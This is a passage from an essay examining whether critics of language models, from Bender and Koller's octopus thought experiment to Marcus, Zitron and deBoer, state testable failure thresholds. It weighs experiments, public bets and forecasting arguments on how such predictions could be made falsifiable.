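a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that it can convey. To understand e is to recover i. A model that learns only by predicting text sees plenty of expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which goes with which. They compare it to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

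Unlike Searle, they expect the lack of understanding to show in a system's behaviour. They argue that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

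| What A writes about | What Bender and Koller expect | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | The octopus passes as B | Small talk only has to be coherent |
| How to build a coconut catapult | It may get away with "Cool idea, great job!" | A reads meaning into a stock reply |
| Fighting off a bear with some sticks | It fails, unless the bear eats A first | It can't connect the words to real objects |

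Bender and Koller also tried two prompts on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In the first, a man chased by a bear asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks. None of the five continuations would have helped him. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with a line of dialogue with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that this addition problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text.

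Bender and Koller describe two more tests without running them. One is to train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs output, and then ask it to run a program. The other is to train a model on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit the tests are unfair, but say a system that had learned what the language means would pass them.

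### Did later models refute these claims?

The arithmetic claim failed within months. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. In OpenAI's tests, it got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included worked examples, and about 77% right without them. "Three plus five" was also a poor choice of prompt, because the answer appears on many web pages and a model can memorise it.

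The successes of today's chatbots can't refute a claim about models that learn from text alone, because companies also train these chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, on images and on the results of running code. For the same reason, Bender and Koller's argument doesn't imply any limit on these chatbots.

One commenter on Feuillade--Montixi and Peigné's *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, held that events had quickly falsified the claims. Models could solve the original prompts in 2020, and researchers had since connected text models to cameras and robot controls without retraining them, which suggests that the models had already learned a lot about what words such as "rope" refer to. The commenter also pointed out that the bear question has no single right answer, because people should fight off one of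 the two main kinds of North American bear and play dead for the other. When the question names the kind of bear, the commenter wrote, language models get it right.

Another commenter thought only the "three plus five" claim had clearly failed. Bender and Koller say the islanders spent their evenings exchanging "trivial notes", and whether anyone has refuted the octopus claims depends on what those notes contained. If the notes never mentioned building anything, a human child might not have coped with the catapult either. This commenter considered the claims about Java and photographs probably true but uninteresting, because developers can train a model on all sorts of material.

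The first commenter replied that Bender and Koller never say the islanders exchanged *only* trivial notes. That is correct, and in the story A has also talked about ropes and nails.

The second commenter is right that nobody has run the octopus test as described. A model trained on many pages about bears and weapons is not in the octopus's position. But Bender and Koller can't use this defence, because they say the amount of text makes no difference, however long the octopus listens. If the octopus fails only because the islanders never discussed weapons, a model trained on text about weapons might succeed, and the story doesn't support their general claim. If it fails because text can never convey what words refer to, then good advice about bears from a model trained only on text would be evidence against their claim.

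### What "stochastic parrot" claims

The first commenter had attributed the octopus and the prompts to a different paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and another reader noticed the mistake. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published that paper in 2021, and it is mainly about the harms of large language models. It contains no octopus and no list of prompts that models will fail. Its famous phrase, "stochastic parrot", describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language "without any reference to meaning". In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges complains that the paper should have been two papers, one raising valid concerns about harms and the other making a mistaken claim about meaning.

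*Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender, treats the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a metaphor. Nobody can test a metaphor until someone states what it implies, and people have drawn very different implications from this one. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven versions.

| Version | What it claims about language models | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only choose words by how often one follows another | Refuted |
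| Optimisation artefact | Their competence is brittle and collapses on unfamiliar cases | Weak or refuted |
| Unreasoning | They lack the internal steps that make up reasoning | Weak or refuted |
| Frozen | They cannot revise their beliefs | Refuted |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Weak |
| Social | They cannot be answerable for what they say | No test can refute it |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul | No test can refute it |

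A reader of the post objected that the list leaves out the link between words and the physical world, which is the main point of the octopus story. The same reader doubted that the 2021 paper makes the Markovian claim. The verdicts are one writer's opinion, but the table shows how two people can both use the phrase "stochastic parrot" and disagree about what evidence would change their minds.

### Predicting the errors

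A critic who claims that a model does not understand something can make the claim testable by predicting where the model will go wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, it should fail on questions where the shortcut doesn't work, even if people find those questions no harder than the others.

Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study of BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77% on a test in which it chose the assumption that made an argument work. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao suspected that BERT was relying on cue words such as "not", which appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. When they added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that each cue word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, BERT's score fell to chance.

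In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to test newer models. They define the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the view that a model's output depends only on which words tend to occur together and other superficial patterns. They tested it by describing invented languages whose rules conflict with ordinary text. One such rule might require every sentence to begin with its last word. The prompts contained no examples to copy, so a model that depended on familiar word patterns should have drifted back towards ordinary text.

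The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen with and without its "thinking" mode. They collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of the five set-ups, using three wordings of nearly every prompt. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations into the invented languages matched the answer key exactly. The outputs of Llama, included as a model trained only to predict text, moved less strongly in the right direction than the others. Familiar phrasing still strongly influenced the outputs.

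This is good evidence against the narrow hypothesis that Zimmerman and colleagues tested. They looked for clear cases of rule-following and did not try to get the best performance from each model, so the experiment can't show how reliable models are with unfamiliar rules. They also say the experiment doesn't demonstrate human-like understanding, and they concede that almost everything in it is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count. A critic who accepts that broad definition can call any success pattern matching, but can no longer use the claim to predict errors.

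The strongest current models also handle rewording fairly well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models usually stayed correct across every variant of a question, although weaker models often didn't. The exam would have refuted a critic who predicted that the best models would do much worse on it after small changes to the questions.

### Predicting what is inside the model

A critic can instead predict what researchers will find when they examine a model's internal activity. Bender and Koller come close to this when they write, in discussing the photographs, that English sentences give a system trained only on text no information about which things in the world a speaker might mean. If so, nothing inside a text model should help anyone match its words to pictures.

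*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that tested almost exactly this. A text model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a vision model does the same for pictures. The numbers from two separately trained models can't be compared directly, but the patterns of similarity among them can. For example, a text model places "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "truck", and a vision model does the same with pictures of cats, dogs and trucks.

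Researchers can therefore look for the pairing of words and pictures that makes the two patterns agree best. Let T(i, j) be the similarity between words i and j, and V(i, j) the similarity between picture categories i and j. In its simplest form, the task is to find the pairing π that minimises

Σ (T(i, j) − V(π(i), π(j)))²,

added up over all pairs of words. Ten words and ten picture categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough for a computer to try them all. Schnaus and colleagues matched up to 100% of the categories correctly in a small trial of this size. They then built a classifier without using any labelled pictures. It put 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into the right one of ten categories. Guessing would get 10%.

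This result bears more directly on Bender and Koller's claim than a chatbot's answers do. They accepted that models learn which words are similar in meaning, but called similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Schnaus and colleagues used similarity alone to connect words with pictures, and classified half the photographs correctly.

Knowing a few connections between words and things also helps. Ramidi and Scharp describe Aho and colleagues' simulation of early word learning, in which a program had to match two new words to two new pictures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the program was right about 80% of the time once it knew 21 words and their pictures, and about 90% once it knew 83. An octopus that had seen a few of the islanders' belongings might have learned a good deal about the rest.

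These experiments are still far from Bender and Koller's test. Sorting pictures into ten categories is much easier than counting jumping dogs, and a separate program written by the researchers did the matching, not the text model itself. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the shared patterns may exist only because humans on Earth produced all the data. That is a good objection to calling the patterns universal, but it doesn't show that text contains no information about what words refer to. If people write about the same world that they photograph, some of its structure will end up in the text.

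### The slide from behaviour to inner nature

Claims about understanding often change during an argument. A critic says that language models can't do a task because they don't understand it. A model then does the task, and the critic replies that it still doesn't *really* understand. The model's success disproves the original claim, which set a limit on behaviour. The new claim is about the model's inner nature and may still be true. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel calls this kind of retreat from a bold claim to a safer one a "motte-and-bailey".

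Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation shows how easily a claim about understanding can become impossible to refute. They mention models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if such models became as accurate as those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, which sets a clear threshold for failure. But they immediately add that the surprising consequence might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. With that addition, no translation result can count against them, though they deserve credit for raising the possibility in advance.

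Bender has also made a claim that could be about either behaviour or mechanism. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. As a claim about behaviour, this is false, since GPT-4's score on MMLU was more than three times the 25% expected from guessing. Bender may have meant that the models learn to produce likely text, so correct answers are only a by-product. A high score can't refute that claim about mechanism, but the claim also gives users no reason to expect random answers.

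Critics don't necessarily make this shift deliberately. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes it to the vagueness of the phrase, which lets them move to another version without acknowledging that the first has failed. *Against LLM Reductionism* recommends caution about two separate questions, what language models will be able to do and what can happen inside them. Knowing that developers train a model to predict the next word doesn't settle either question, because nobody fully knows how the trained model works.

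Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake of inferring a system's inner nature from a high score. Bender and Koller wrote their paper partly because researchers were citing BERT's test results as evidence that it "understands" sentences.

### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

Critics can fairly reply that a system may pass a test by the wrong mechanism. BERT's score of 77% seemed to show that it understood arguments, until Niven and Kao removed the cue words that had helped it. Zimmerman and colleagues, who reject the strong parrot hypothesis, agree that plausible output doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it.

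Behaviour can rule out some mechanisms, the simplest of which is a stored list of replies. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, that would leave 10⁴⁰ strings, far too many for any machine to store a reply to each. Bender and Koller use a similar argument to show that the octopus in their thought experiment could not rely on memorised answers. A system that responds well to a wide range of new sentences must be working out its replies, whether or not that counts as understanding.

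A critic who suspects that a system reaches its answers by the wrong mechanism should therefore name the mechanism and predict where it will fail, as Niven and Kao did. If the critic expects the mechanism to answer every possible question correctly, the dispute is the one Searle started, and test scores are irrelevant to it.

Suppose a critic thinks that language models follow stories only by tracking which names appear near which objects. That critic can predict that the models will make errors when one character secretly moves another's keys and the text keeps mentioning the new hiding place beside the owner's name. The critic can also predict that researchers who examine the models' internal activity will find no separate record of where the owner believes the keys are.

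## Why do many critics decline to name a failure threshold?

Nobody seems to have counted how many critics of AI publish predictions as specific as the one about the hidden keys. The common complaint that critics avoid such predictions rests on examples, and there are plenty of counterexamples. Marcus, Litt and Barnett all named results that would make them lose a bet.

The closest thing to a count covers only one critic, Gary Marcus. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022, nearly five per post. The models rated Marcus more right than wrong on the claims that evidence could settle, and his specific, technical claims did best. No human checked the verdicts. When readers objected to this on frontpage, which republishes Hacker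 News discussions, davegoldblatt called it a fair critique and invited them to spot-check the data.

Even a perfect version of this analysis wouldn't count failure thresholds. A claim such as "the next model will still invent facts" is testable, but Marcus may never have said what view he would give up if it proved false. To count thresholds properly, readers would need to take a random sample of essays by critics and enthusiasts and record whether each essay names a result its writer would accept as a refutation. If 10% of the critics' essays and 20% of the enthusiasts' essays did, a hundred from each group would barely be enough to detect the difference.

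Enthusiasts can be just as vague. Musk didn't define the "digital superintelligence" he expected in 2025 or 2026. Fredrik deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will transform the economy, points out in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* that nobody has given criteria for recognising the "singularity", the supposed moment when AI starts to improve itself uncontrollably. Without criteria, he argues, nobody can ever declare a prediction about it wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same charge against people who warn that AI will destroy the world, and complain that these people have no standard argument for others to answer.

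Some people who expect fast progress state their predictions more carefully. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Deciding whether an AI is "intelligent enough" would still take a lot of judgment, but readers can see what he expects and when.

### Two essays about what AI lacks

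Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* opens by asking the reader to predict a coin flip. The writer says this is hard only because the reader lacks information, since anyone who knew everything relevant about the toss could predict it. The example specifies a task and a condition, and "not ever" covers every date, so it lacks only a numerical failure threshold. A machine that knows nothing about the tosses should call about 500 out of 1,000 correctly, and calling 600 correctly by luck would be almost impossible.

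Predicting a coin flip doesn't test anything specific to AI, because people can't do it either. The argument would matter more for events such as elections, where forecasters have some of the relevant information. A critic who extends the argument to such events has to specify what information the machine gets and how accurate its predictions must be to refute the claim.

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author wrote that AI's recent mathematical results were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. They had not yet seen AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. This describes an ability, but it doesn't specify how much human help is allowed or who decides whether a framework is new and substantial. They say it could be months, years or decades before AI develops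 one, and guess "sooner rather than later".

Schneier and his co-author expect AI to acquire this ability, so they don't need to name a threshold for the future, but their claim about the present still needs a standard. The essay mentions Claude's unsuccessful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. About three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Marcus doubts that the proof is technically innovative, but someone else might find a new framework in it, and the essay provides no standard for settling the disagreement.

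### Developers can train on published examples

Marcus has the strongest grounds for this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, newer models no longer made most of the errors on his lists by 2022, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem was gone. François Chollet has described how companies pay large numbers of people to write training examples that patch known weaknesses. If a company can patch any example a critic publishes, a critic who stakes a general claim on one example may see the prediction fail even if the general claim is true.

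A critic can avoid this problem by keeping the test secret, and can also check whether patching is happening. Suppose the critic writes 100 questions, publishes a random half and hides the rest. A year later, a new model gets 48 of the 50 published questions right but only 30 of the 50 hidden ones. That gap is almost five times its standard error, so patching is a much better explanation than luck. If the model instead gets 48 published and 47 hidden questions right, the critic can't attribute its success to patching of the published examples. The threshold should apply only to the hidden half.

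The worry that models will be trained on the test questions is a good reason to hide them, but it doesn't explain why a critic would also keep the passing score secret.

### A company might pass the test and advertise the result

A critic may also fear that a model will technically meet a threshold without having the ability the threshold was meant to measure. The model's developer could then quote the critic's concession in its advertising.

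This fear has good grounds. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" was a marketing term from the start, and that researchers have promoted large datasets and collections of tasks as substitutes for general ability. Others then treated high scores on these as evidence of "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding".

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was so weak that it meant little for policy. A sceptic who had accepted it as a failure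 threshold might later have to concede that machines had matched human intelligence, based only on exams in three subjects.

Refusing to name a threshold gives critics little protection, because companies can still choose their own benchmarks and advertise the scores. Critics have more control over the message if they write the concession in advance. A critic could write, for example, "If a model passes these exams by 2030, I was wrong about exams. I still expect that no model will be able to run a physics laboratory for a month without help." A company can still quote only the first sentence, but anyone can look up the second and see that the critic wrote both at the same time.

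### The burden of proof

Some critics think they shouldn't have to name a threshold, because whoever sells a system should prove that it works. Bender notes that companies infer general capabilities from performance on finite sets of questions. She argues that these inferences are unsupported without a theory of how a system produces the right outputs more often than chance. She suggests that testers may be mistaking word patterns for reasoning.

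The argument is sound for a critic who says only that a claimed capability hasn't been shown. If a company sells a pill for back pain that hasn't had a proper trial, a doctor can refuse to prescribe it without predicting that it will fail.

However, saying that AI can't do something goes further than saying that nobody has shown it can, and critics who make the stronger claim need to support it. Even critics who only express doubt should be able to say what evidence would be enough, because otherwise no company could ever meet the burden of proof. They can do this without making a prediction, just as a medicines regulator can agree with a drug company on the main measure of success before a trial starts without predicting the result.

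Bender's demand for a theory is also too strong if the only question is whether a system can do a task. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone discovered how it worked. A theory is more important for predicting how a system will behave in untested conditions. Bender also wants developers to test AI systems rigorously, even "severely", before anyone uses them. Such testing requires deciding beforehand which results would count as failure, so her own position gives companies a reason to publish thresholds.

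Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on which mistake would be worse. A hospital should assume that a diagnostic program doesn't work until the seller shows that it does. A government worried that AI could help terrorists make a weapon can't safely assume that AI lacks this ability until someone proves otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, argue in a footnote that people who want governments to restrict AI because of a high risk of extinction must justify their estimates of that risk.

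### Is the future too uncertain for probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that forecasts about AI are guesses "dressed up as numbers". They describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use records of past accidents, and an astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with a physical model to estimate the risk of a large one. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable model, which leaves only personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

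A forecaster's record on other questions can't show whose judgement to trust, because ordinary scores barely register exaggerated fears of rare events. AI as Normal Technology gives a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Let ε be the lowest probability that the second forecaster will give, here 0.01. The average difference between their Brier scores is then about

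ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3,

or 0.0000003. Luck changes the scores by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one could be expected to come out ahead with 95% confidence, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

Those huge numbers depend partly on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough for the Brier score. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has a record that long either.

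In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that the uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims too. They say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident about whether a policy would raise or lower it.

The argument is a poor reason to avoid predictions about capabilities, even if it holds for extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of extinction risk in public policy, but they think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and meaningful, as long as the outcome is unambiguous. They have also agreed that the arrival of strong AGI within a decade would count against their own "normal technology" view.

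A failure threshold doesn't require a probability. A critic who finds numerical forecasts meaningless can still write "If a model does this by 2030, I was wrong," which commits them to a result without saying how likely it is.

### Criticism that isn't about capability

Some critics care mainly about what AI does to people, and a list of tasks it can't do wouldn't address that. Much of Bender's article is about companies that take writers' work without payment, badly paid people who label data, and institutions that use software to avoid responsibility for decisions.

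Joseph Weizenbaum built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became a critic of AI. In 1976 he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but insisted that "they ought not be given such tasks". No test score could refute his objection, because he had already granted that computers could make these decisions. People can argue against his view on moral grounds, but it's unreasonable to ask him for a failure threshold.

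Many criticisms about harm, reliability or economics do contain factual claims that can have thresholds, though. Bender writes that chatbots aren't a suitable technology for finding information. Someone who holds that view could say how often a chatbot would have to give a correct answer with a genuine source to be suitable.

In February 2026 deBoer went further and put numbers on an economic claim. He offered Alexander a bet that the US economy would stay basically normal until February 2029. He explained that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas a fuzzy term like AGI lets people change the criteria later (quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *AI and the Economy*). DeBoer would win only if all his conditions held. *zeshen's Shortform* lists several of them.

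| Measure | Condition for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No higher than 18% |
| People aged 25–54 who are working or looking for work | At least 68% |
| Jobs in each official occupational category | No category loses half or more |
| Size of the economy, adjusted for inflation | Between 30% smaller and 35% larger than in February 2026 |
| Growth in labour productivity | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |

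Most of these limits are very generous to deBoer. Productivity could grow by 6% a year, roughly three times its usual rate, and he would still win. But the condition about occupations could easily make him lose. US statisticians divide jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and the listed condition doesn't specify which level counts. If each of 800 occupations had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs, there would be about a 55% chance of this happening to at least one. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every listed condition except this one, because some of the categories are so small.

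TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that Alexander balked at the terms of the bet. That's understandable, because someone can expect AI to do most knowledge work eventually and still doubt that unemployment will pass 18% within three years.

### What others suspect

Opponents often suspect that critics are also protecting their reputations, which a clear mistake would hurt more than a vague claim. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that forecasters get bad press whenever something they gave a 70% chance doesn't happen, as the website FiveThirtyEight did after the 2016 US election. The panellists who hesitated over Yudkowsky's question may have had the same fear. These are only impressions, and the most detailed study of one AI critic's record suggests that mistakes can do surprisingly little harm to a critic's reputation.

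The critic Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, regards the AI industry as a bubble. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu found that Zitron's predictions had generally failed. In November 2024, for example, Zitron described Meta as a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% that year and again the next. He also said Google's CEO should be fired for forecasting that the Gemini app would reach 500 million users, and the app reached 750 million.

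Zitron's audience doesn't seem to have minded his failed predictions much. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* complains that outlets such as Vanity Fair still give him soft interviews, and that the magazine asked him only one question about those predictions. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to express strong opinions without any doubt. If he's right, critics gain followers by sounding certain, which they can do with or without a failure threshold.

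Luu adds that most of Zitron's later predictions were either impossible to falsify or not yet due. This may be because Zitron became more careful after his earlier mistakes, but Luu doesn't say how many were unfalsifiable, and recent predictions are less likely to have come due. Luu also worked from a list of predictions that ChatGPT had compiled, and left out some that couldn't be wrong. One was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

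The same thing happens to optimists. Luu had earlier reviewed predictions by well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Fans of one of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, still say 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu puts the figure at 7% for the same predictions. A gap that large must partly reflect how strictly each side reads the wording. Either way, Kurzweil's reputation seems to have survived Luu's review.

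In a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than the others. Many whose forecasts failed explained the failure away, for instance by saying they had only got the timing wrong.

This is good evidence that pundits can prosper without being accurate, but not that critics of AI are vague in order to protect themselves. Tetlock studied political and economic forecasts, and his experts couldn't choose to be vague because he wrote the questions and asked for probabilities. Journalists may also prefer confident guests. Even a critic who does avoid thresholds out of fear may still be right about AI.

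### Sceptics who invite bets

Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, is instead trying to find people to bet against. Bouchard has openly offered to bet on a slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, an AI bubble, and a fleet of at least 100,000 fully self-driving cars in North America within three years, which Bouchard doesn't expect. The offer also covers household robots, though Bouchard says those terms still need work.

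One reader took up the revenue bet and would win if Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $200 billion by 1 June 2027. The reader put the chance of that at 60–70%. Because Anthropic might be a public company by then, the reader asked that revenue of $50 billion in the second quarter of 2027 also count as a win. On 20 July 2026 the two bettors were still working out the details by email.

The stake was only $20, which the loser would give to a charity of the winner's choice. Bouchard says that larger bets for private gain aren't legally enforceable and may be illegal in some places. He says the purpose is to get people to commit publicly to dated predictions. The website Long Bets works similarly, with a minimum stake of $200 and all winnings going to charity. Its first bet, between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, is about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by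 2029.

Another reader asked why Bouchard didn't bet against the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Somebody replied that such a bet can lose an unlimited amount, and that a sceptic who is right about a crash but a year early can still lose a fortune. A sceptic can know that AI is overrated without knowing when investors will notice.

Sceptics who do agree on terms may find that the available measures don't quite fit their claim. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a sceptic called Remmelt would win $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026 and lose $5,000 if it doesn't. The bet defines a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's annual revenue falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion. The bettors admit that good criteria were hard to find. For example,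 Remmelt would lose if share prices halved while all three companies kept selling more.

Some people have bet large sums despite the legal doubts. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US economic output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho are risking $240,000 that it won't, against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At those odds, each side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession wouldn't count. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute over the result, but the two sides haven't chosen one yet.

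Critics can also agree to a threshold during an ordinary argument. In October 2025, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. When pressed by a commenter, the sceptic agreed to count it as a novel idea if a language model could read the mathematics literature on request and come up with new proofs. A year later, OpenAI published its hundreds of mathematical results and said most of them came from a single prompt. OpenAI had chosen the problems, so the results don't exactly match what the sceptic described. They are close enough that it would be reasonable to concede this point, though the forecast about AGI remains open.

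### Which objections can a better prediction answer?

A critic can deal with several of these objections by changing the form of the prediction.

| Objection | What the critic can do |
|---|---|
| Developers will train on my examples | Keep the test secret and publish only the passing score |
| I don't know when it will happen | Give a range of dates |
| It depends on what developers build | Make the forecast conditional |
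| A model could meet the wording but lack the ability | Name a judge and describe the ability in advance |

Schneier and his co-author could replace "a few months, a few years or a few decades" with probabilities, such as a 10% chance of a new framework by the end of 2027, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050. That forecast is very uncertain but still informative, because a new framework in early 2027 would be a surprise. They could also ask three named mathematicians to decide whether a framework is new and substantial.

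Conditional forecasts suit critics who object to one kind of AI. Marcus, for instance, thinks that language models have inherent limits and wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules. He could predict that no system that relies on a language model alone will do a certain task by 2030. The prediction would still hold if a different kind of system succeeded. But he would have to define "alone" carefully. One participant in the discussion on frontpage argued that today's AI agents, which use ordinary programs to check and guide a language model, are already the kind of hybrid Marcus wants. Without a definition, Marcus could attribute every success to hybrids while still counting every failure against language models.

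The numbers in a conditional forecast also have to be consistent. Suppose a critic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-run cyberattack at 1%. The critic can't also say that such an attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

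Weizenbaum's objection can't be restated as a testable prediction because it's a moral one. Neither can the view that a machine could pass every test and still understand nothing. A critic who says only that a company hasn't proved its claims isn't making a prediction, although it's fair to ask what proof would be enough.

Cost is also an obstacle. A good secret test needs questions, human volunteers, a referee and perhaps thousands of dollars of computing, and a critic who writes a newsletter may have none of these. Companies and foundations could pay for such tests without choosing the questions or the referee. A critic with no budget can still publish one sentence giving a task, a date and the score that would change their mind, and let someone else run the test.
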